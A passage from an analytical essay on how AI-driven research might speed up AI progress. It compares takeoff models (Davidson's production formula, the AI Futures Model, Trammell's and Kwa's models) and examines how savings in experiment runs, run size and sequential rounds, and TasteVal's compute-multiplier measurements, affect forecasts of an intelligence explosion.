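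They list several ways to do this. A researcher may realise that earlier observations already answer the question, so a new run is unnecessary. A better-designed test may be just as reliable but faster, which shortens a round. Running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel may take less time than one slow, reliable test, though it requires more runs. One complicated experiment may answer several questions, if the researcher is clever enough to untangle the results. Researchers can also build equipment that performs experiments faster.

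The last method is to skip the test and prepare for every likely answer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest taking the ten best guesses and building something that works whichever is right. Their example is GPS satellites that carried one clock setting based on Einstein's theory of relativity and another that ignored it. An AI laboratory could launch a version of the next round for each likely result of the current one. With ten possible results per round, however, it would need ten versions of the next round and 100 of the one after that.

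Together, these methods cover all three savings. The argument is most useful for rounds, which the numerical estimates mostly leave out, and it gives good reason not to treat today's waiting times as fixed. For example, engineers experiment constantly with software, where a failed test costs little, but they prepare expensive space probes with great care and fit as many experiments as they can into each one.

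It is much less clear how much time the methods would save. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, where better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years. The project still took 13 of its planned 15 years, so the example doesn't show a large speedup from working on the bottlenecks. However, the original plan may already have allowed for better methods, and a superhuman researcher might have found them much sooner.

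Their other main example is general relativity. Astronomers confirmed one of its predictions during the solar eclipse of 1919, but careful physicists could already tell that the theory was right from how it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Waiting for the eclipse did not delay real progress.

This would work in AI research only if researchers could settle a question by thinking hard enough about existing results. Einstein had a precise theory that left very little room for adjustment. Machine learning has no comparable theory for most design choices, so the SmolLM3 team had to test whether scientific papers make good training data. The gains from past records in the prediction tests show that old experiments contain unused information, though not enough to make new ones unnecessary.

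When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer, it often wrote down numerical predictions before its experiments and listed the conditions under which it would abandon them. These habits make it easier to act on an early result instead of waiting for the final one.

The longest waits are for full training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. A laboratory could avoid some of these runs by repeatedly improving a model it already has, or shorten them with more efficient training methods. Nobody has direct evidence of how much either approach would reduce the waiting.

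## How takeoff models use the three savings

Forecasters use takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI progress speeds up once AI does AI research, to turn guesses about research speed into dates. These models need a rule for how much progress a laboratory makes with given amounts of labour and compute. Most of these rules can easily represent fewer runs and smaller runs, because both have the same effect as extra chips, but they usually have no way to represent fewer rounds.

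### A ceiling on the pace of progress

The simplest rule comes from economics. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson applies a standard production formula to AI research:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all relative to today, so each starts at 1. Davidson sets a, the weight on compute, at 0.5. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ makes the inputs complements.

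Suppose compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the formula reduces to Y = (aK^ρ)^(1/ρ), which is a^(1/ρ) × K. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5) × K, or 32K, so even an unlimited supply of researchers could make software progress only 32 times as fast on today's chips.

The table shows the pace for several values of ρ. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

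| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 900 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 316 | No ceiling |

The column for 900 times the labour corresponds to the scenario in Forethought's five interviews. The average answer, adjusted to cover software alone, was about 10, which fits ρ = −0.2. I wouldn't rely on this match, because the answers varied enormously and the interviewees assumed that compute would keep growing.

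Now suppose researchers can get the same results from half as many runs, each using half as much compute. Each result then takes a quarter of the compute, so the existing chips do the work of four times as many. K rises from 1 to 4, and the ceiling rises from 32 to 128. Cutting only the number of runs to a quarter, or only their size, would have the same effect.

The gain is smaller when labour is limited. Raising K to 4 makes progress 2.9 times as fast with 900 times today's labour, but only 1.9 times as fast with today's labour. Smaller runs count as extra compute only if they yield as much information as the larger runs they replace. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* notes that if compute can be a hard bottleneck, then past some point an experiment a tenth of the size must yield a tenth as much information. Shrinking runs beyond that point does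 not raise K.

Cutting rounds doesn't change K. A project that does its 600 runs in 15 rounds instead of 30 uses the same number of GPU-hours, so the formula gives no speedup, even for a laboratory that spends most of its time waiting. The formula also has no minimum duration for any part of the work, so progress can be arbitrarily fast with enough labour and compute together.

Davidson has considered a version in which experiments must be run one after another, so that returns to labour and compute both diminish beyond a certain pace. He doubts it because it would mean that extra research in other sciences becomes useless beyond some level, and he knows of no case where that has happened. But the history of other sciences is weak evidence here, because their number of researchers has never grown several hundredfold within a few years.

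### Why Davidson expects a high ceiling

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. Epoch AI's sceptical argument used a figure from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

Some of his reasons concern the quality of the estimates, which typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

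Estimates of ρ that cover longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. A factory may need decades to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

He also finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible, given everything that abundant researchers could do to design experiments better, shrink them or stop them early. This judgement is reasonable, but it isn't independent evidence about ρ, because the maximum speed is what the formula is meant to calculate.

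He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The limit on progress therefore rises from 32 to 64 after one doubling of efficiency and to 128 after two. The sceptical argument depended on one essential input being fixed, but on this view neither input is.

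This works only if experiments at a fixed ability remain informative. If researchers need near-frontier runs, the required size grows with the frontier and the gain disappears. Whether near-frontier runs are needed also explains why Whitfill and Wu's two estimates fell on opposite sides of one. Even if fixed-ability experiments remain informative, smaller experiments relieve only the throughput limit, unless the laboratory uses part of the gain to shorten its runs.

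Davidson lists his reasons roughly from least to most important, and the last is that a shortage of compute can stop progress only if it blocks every route to better AI. Some routes may need few expensive experiments. For example, researchers could improve the software that lets a finished model use tools and carry out long tasks, or use the model to produce data for training the next one. Laboratories would shift to whichever route made the best use of abundant researchers. Davidson doesn't estimate how much progress any of these routes would produce.

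Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Within his range for ρ, bottlenecks matter little at first and a great deal later, as the table shows.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. It separates the work of carrying out experiments from the skill of choosing them.

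The model first combines coding labour L and experiment compute C into experiment throughput, X:

X = [αC̃^ρ + (1 − α)L̃^ρ]^(1/ρ), where C̃ = C^0.65 and L̃ = L^0.5

This is Davidson's formula with two penalties for working in parallel. By default, ten times as many chips count as only 4.5 times as much compute, and 100 times as many coders as only ten times as much labour. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, so labour and compute are slightly complementary.

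The modellers expect that ten times as much experiment compute would currently speed up research only about 2.5 times, because coding is also a constraint. Their 90% interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour with today's compute is 2 to 201 times, which covers nearly every position in the debate about compute bottlenecks.

Research taste, T, then multiplies the result:

research effort = T × X

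growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / S^β

S is software efficiency, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. A median human researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile had a taste of 3.7 in the original version. AI taste grows as a power of effective compute, and AI systems replace the human researchers whose taste they surpass. Better software therefore improves AI taste, which leads to further software improvements.

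This loop can be strong enough to accelerate by itself. Suppose compute and coding labour stay fixed, and software efficiency doubles. Improvements are now 2^β times as hard to find, but the better AI system has 2^m times as much taste, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If m is greater than β, the next doubling takes less time than the last. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. Its probability was 38% under Lifland's original parameters.

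Multiplying by T means that doubling taste doubles the pace of research, whatever limited it before, even waiting time. That is correct if better judgement makes each round of experiments achieve twice as much, so that a project needs half as many rounds, but wrong if it only weeds out bad runs within each round, because the number of rounds then stays the same.

### A compute multiplier is not the same as taste

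Jaffe and Sherburn measured a compute multiplier of 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, relative to the best human experts. A compute multiplier and taste appear in different places in the AI Futures Model's equations, so this result does not translate directly into a taste 2.3 times as good as theirs.

A researcher who needs 2.3 times less compute for the same result effectively has 2.3 times as many chips. In the model, this raises C̃ by a factor of 2.3^0.65, or about 1.7. Throughput also rises 1.7 times if coding labour is unlimited, but by less if it is scarce. The modellers expect that today ten times the compute would produce 2.5 times the research effort, and at that rate throughput would rise about 1.4 times. A compute multiplier would have to be at least 3.6 to be worth as much as a 2.3-fold improvement in taste.

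The more generous conversion is defensible because TasteVal's multiplier measures time saved on a single GPU. The exponent of 0.65 penalizes spreading work over more chips, which nobody did in this test.

Whether the penalty applies depends on which saving the multiplier came from, and TasteVal can't show which one it was. If Opus 5.5 would also need 2.3 times fewer rounds in a large laboratory, or 2.3 times shorter ones, the pace could rise by the full 2.3 times. If it would only need fewer runs in each round, the effect is the same as having a bigger cluster, and the pace could rise by at most 1.7 times.

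### TasteVal's effect on the forecast

The model's forecasts depend most on how fast taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their results with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on this index. Kokotajlo's parameters for the AI Futures Model imply that taste doubles about every 8 points.

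They then put 4.6 in place of 8 and ran the model 10,000 times.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive and present the results as extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues, that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on tasks that fit on one GPU, and that unmeasured skills, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve at the same rate.

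The substitution also treats the compute multiplier as taste. If the multiplier acts like extra chips instead, each doubling of it multiplies research effort by at most 2^0.65, or about 1.57. Doubling research effort would then take 4.6/0.65 points on the index, or about 7.1. That is close to the 8 that Kokotajlo had already assumed, so the chance of a taste-only singularity would probably stay much nearer to 51% than to 88%.

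Most of the change in the forecast therefore depends on an assumption about rounds that TasteVal didn't test. Even without the conversion, the 95% interval for the rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's figure.

The error could also go the other way. Jaffe and Sherburn think a multiplier measured with many experiments in parallel would probably grow faster than the one they measured. An AI system can track hundreds of simultaneous runs more easily than a person can, so this is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

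The modellers saw early TasteVal results before the full paper came out. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland raised his parameter for how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of top human taste from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo kept his speed parameter at 3 because it was already higher. These adjustments are much smaller than the direct substitution, and I think they are more sensible given the problem with the conversion.

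### Measuring responses instead of choosing a formula

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. They ask how strongly research responds to better AI at present, which someone could measure without knowing the formula behind it. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find
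- the response of research effort to AI capabilities
- the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms

On existing data, the product reaches one if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents launched. By this estimate, progress was not yet accelerating by itself in September 2026, although they think the effect of each point has been growing.

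They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, in order to apply historical data. Its growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much a company spends on each. If experiments make up 60% of research spending, a researcher who doubles what each GPU-hour achieves raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The spending share plays the same role as the exponent of 0.65 in the AI Futures Model.

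Jaffe and Sherburn also substituted the multiplier into this framework, this time treating it as extra compute. One doubling per 4.6 points makes experiments about 15% more productive per point. They scaled this gain by the share of spending on experiments that AI directs. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain itself for most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better AI researchers. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. This use of TasteVal is more careful than the one that produced 88%, and its answer depends more on the assumptions.

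Weighting by spending works for small changes because a company that spends sensibly gets about as much from its last dollar of compute as from its last dollar of salaries. It may fail for large changes. If experiments needed a tenth of the compute, waiting for results could become the main constraint, and weighting by spending would then greatly overstate the value of further compute savings.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for such changes in general, since their condition can hold for a while and then fail. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. Progress could then speed up for a while and stall when questions that take more resources to answer become the bottleneck.

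Other modellers leave experiments out on purpose. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so none of the three savings in experiments appears in his model. The model requires AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to do them with less and less compute, and it produces an explosion in 49% of simulations. A single exponent accounts for duplicated work among researchers working in parallel, so extra research always helps, though less and less. Tadepalli says the model can't show whether a shortage of experiment compute would prevent an explosion.

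### Waiting for training

A new algorithm improves an AI system only after someone trains a model with it. The original AI Futures Model left out this delay. It multiplied all the training compute used so far by current software efficiency, as if every discovery immediately improved models that had already been trained.

In August 2026, the modellers began to simulate the training of the leading model explicitly, which made simulated takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Despite their care, they had previously missed the obvious delay from training, and Halstead took the omission as a warning that other sequential bottlenecks might be missing too. He therefore set a minimum of six months, in a quarter of his simulations, between the full automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work.

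*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* uses a modified version of the model to estimate how much longer takeoff would last if a company lost 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training. The estimate is about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

With the exponent of 0.65, cutting experiment compute to a tenth reduces research effort by a factor of about 4.5, while training slows by the full factor of ten. The overall slowdown lies between these figures. It is closer to ten if new ideas quickly become harder to find, because the company then can't easily make up for weaker hardware with better software.

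This shows how heavily the model relies on the throughput limit once AI has automated coding. A researcher who needed only a tenth of the compute for each experiment would make up for the lost experiment compute, but the final training runs would still have only a tenth of their former chips.

The modified version treats training as one continuous run that never restarts, so it accounts for the amount of compute training requires but not the shortest time a run could take.

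### A simulation of teams waiting for runs

Lifland has also written an unfinished simulation of individual experiments. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, the simulation has ten research teams and a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has its own design, programming, running and analysis times, and its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency.

A team does its own work one task at a time but can have up to three experiments running at once. When a run finishes, the team analyses it, and the resulting gain makes the AI systems more capable. More capable AI speeds up design, programming and analysis, but not the runs, although better monitoring can shorten them, for example by letting the team stop them early.

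Suppose each experiment takes two weeks of the team's own work and then a three-week run, and the team can have three runs going at once. The team finishes one experiment every two weeks, though it has room to run one a week. If AI makes the team's work instantaneous, the pace doubles to one experiment a week. A more capable AI can't raise it further while runs still take three weeks, because all three places are full. If monitoring then cuts the average run to a week and a half, the pace doubles again.

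Taste works differently here than in the AI Futures Model. A team with a taste of 8 draws eight experiments at random and runs the one with the largest gain per unit of working time, while a team with a taste of 16 chooses from sixteen. If the value of experiments is lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the best of sixteen is typically only about 1.4 times as valuable as the best of eight. Doubling taste in this model therefore doesn't double progress, so taste values from one model can't be used directly in the other.

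This simulation includes the wait for each run, but not the way one experiment can depend on another. All 10,000 experiments are available from the start, and no result adds an idea to the pool or removes one, so a team with enough places could run them all at once. Real researchers often need one result before they can think of the next experiment.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Trammell's growth model does include such a limit, a cap on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. If a laboratory has 900 times as much research labour but can divide its work only 50 ways, it makes progress as if it had 50 times the labour.

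Fewer or smaller runs make the inputs go further, since the same chips can support more research. Fewer rounds raise the limit, since more of the work can happen at the same time. As in the formula for project time, a saving has no effect if it relaxes a constraint that isn't binding.

We can extend the earlier example to show how this affects an intelligence explosion. Suppose a laboratory with 500 GPUs does a series of projects, each of which needs the result of the one before. The first takes 600 runs in 30 rounds of at least 12 hours each, so its throughput limit is 50 days and its latency limit is 15 days. Each project makes experiments twice as efficient, so the next one needs half as much compute. Assume also that ideas don't get harder to find.

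If a model uses a single number for efficiency, the projects take 50 days, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. Any number of them would fit into 100 days, so the model produces an explosion. The table shows how many days the laboratory actually takes, depending on what happens to the latency limit.

| Change in the latency limit with each project | 5 projects | 10 projects | 20 projects | Any number of projects |
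|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Falls by 10% | 108 | 145 | 179 | 197 |
| Stays at 15 days | 120 | 195 | 345 | No limit |

These rows correspond to Trammell's three growth cases. If the latency limit falls by only 10% each time, the explosion still happens but takes about twice as long. If the limit never changes, efficiency keeps doubling every 15 days, which is exponential growth but not an explosion.

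That exponential growth would still be very fast, at about 24 doublings a year, so a firm limit on rounds doesn't guarantee slow progress. The 10% row is also too generous in the long run, because a project needs at least one round and every round takes some time.

If algorithms have historically improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, then an explosion on fixed inputs won't happen in Trammell's model either. If they have improved faster than inputs have grown, his model leaves the question open, because historical data provide little evidence about limits on parallel work. Most forecasters take this second case as evidence for an explosion. Trammell also treats better taste as a separate way for AI to speed up research. A more capable AI system may advance a field without more copies, so the limit on parallel work applies more to the number of researchers than to their skill.

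### When one number is enough

A single compute multiplier gives the right answer as long as the throughput limit is the longer one throughout. This is most plausible for a laboratory with few chips, or with so many independent projects that other teams always use chips that would otherwise sit idle. The multiplier is also better for estimating a laboratory's total output than how quickly it can complete one chain of discoveries.

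The number overstates acceleration if the savings come from fewer or narrower runs and waiting becomes the constraint. In the example, a forecaster who ignored the latency limit would expect the twentieth project to finish after 100 days, when it would actually take 345. The error is small for the first few projects, so the forecast could fit early data well and still be wrong about later projects.

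A compute multiplier understates acceleration if researchers mainly reduce waiting. With 5,000 GPUs, chips are plentiful enough that the first project's throughput limit is 5 days, while its latency limit is still 15. Suppose a researcher finds a way to do the project in 15 rounds instead of 30, but needs 900 runs instead of 600. The compute multiplier is 0.67, so ranking by compute alone would put this researcher below one who uses the original method, even though the project now takes 7.5 days instead of 15.

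### The case for simple models

Modellers have good reasons not to add every detail. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Thomas Kwa's 8-parameter alternative to the 33-parameter AI Futures Model. Kwa argues that a complex model can be more accurate but is also harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and easier to overfit. In the version of the AI Futures Model he examined, changing one uncertain parameter could move the predicted date of coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

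His model is

growth rate of software efficiency = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Human researchers concentrate on the rest, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one. Labour and compute combine in Cobb–Douglas form, so there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. With Kwa's parameter ranges, a compute multiplier of 2.3 would make software progress 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast. The AI Futures Model gives a similar gain of up to 1.7.

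The median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032. Kwa found that the balance between labour and compute hardly affects this date, because both are growing quickly. He also estimates that the ratio between them changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, so the choice between a Cobb–Douglas function and one with a ceiling makes little difference. This is the best argument for using simple formulas, and the first table in this section supports it, since the results depend much less on ρ for moderate increases in labour than for enormous ones.

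But the argument covers the years before AI takes over the research. METR's note presents the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast progress goes afterwards, and the model leaves out research taste. The three savings matter most in the later period, when labour is practically unlimited and progress is limited by whatever is still scarce.

A model of that period could include waiting and still be simple, because it would need only one more number, such as Halstead's minimum of six months or the latency limit in the chain of projects. Laboratories don't publish how many rounds their discoveries take, so the value is hard to choose, and Halstead had to guess.
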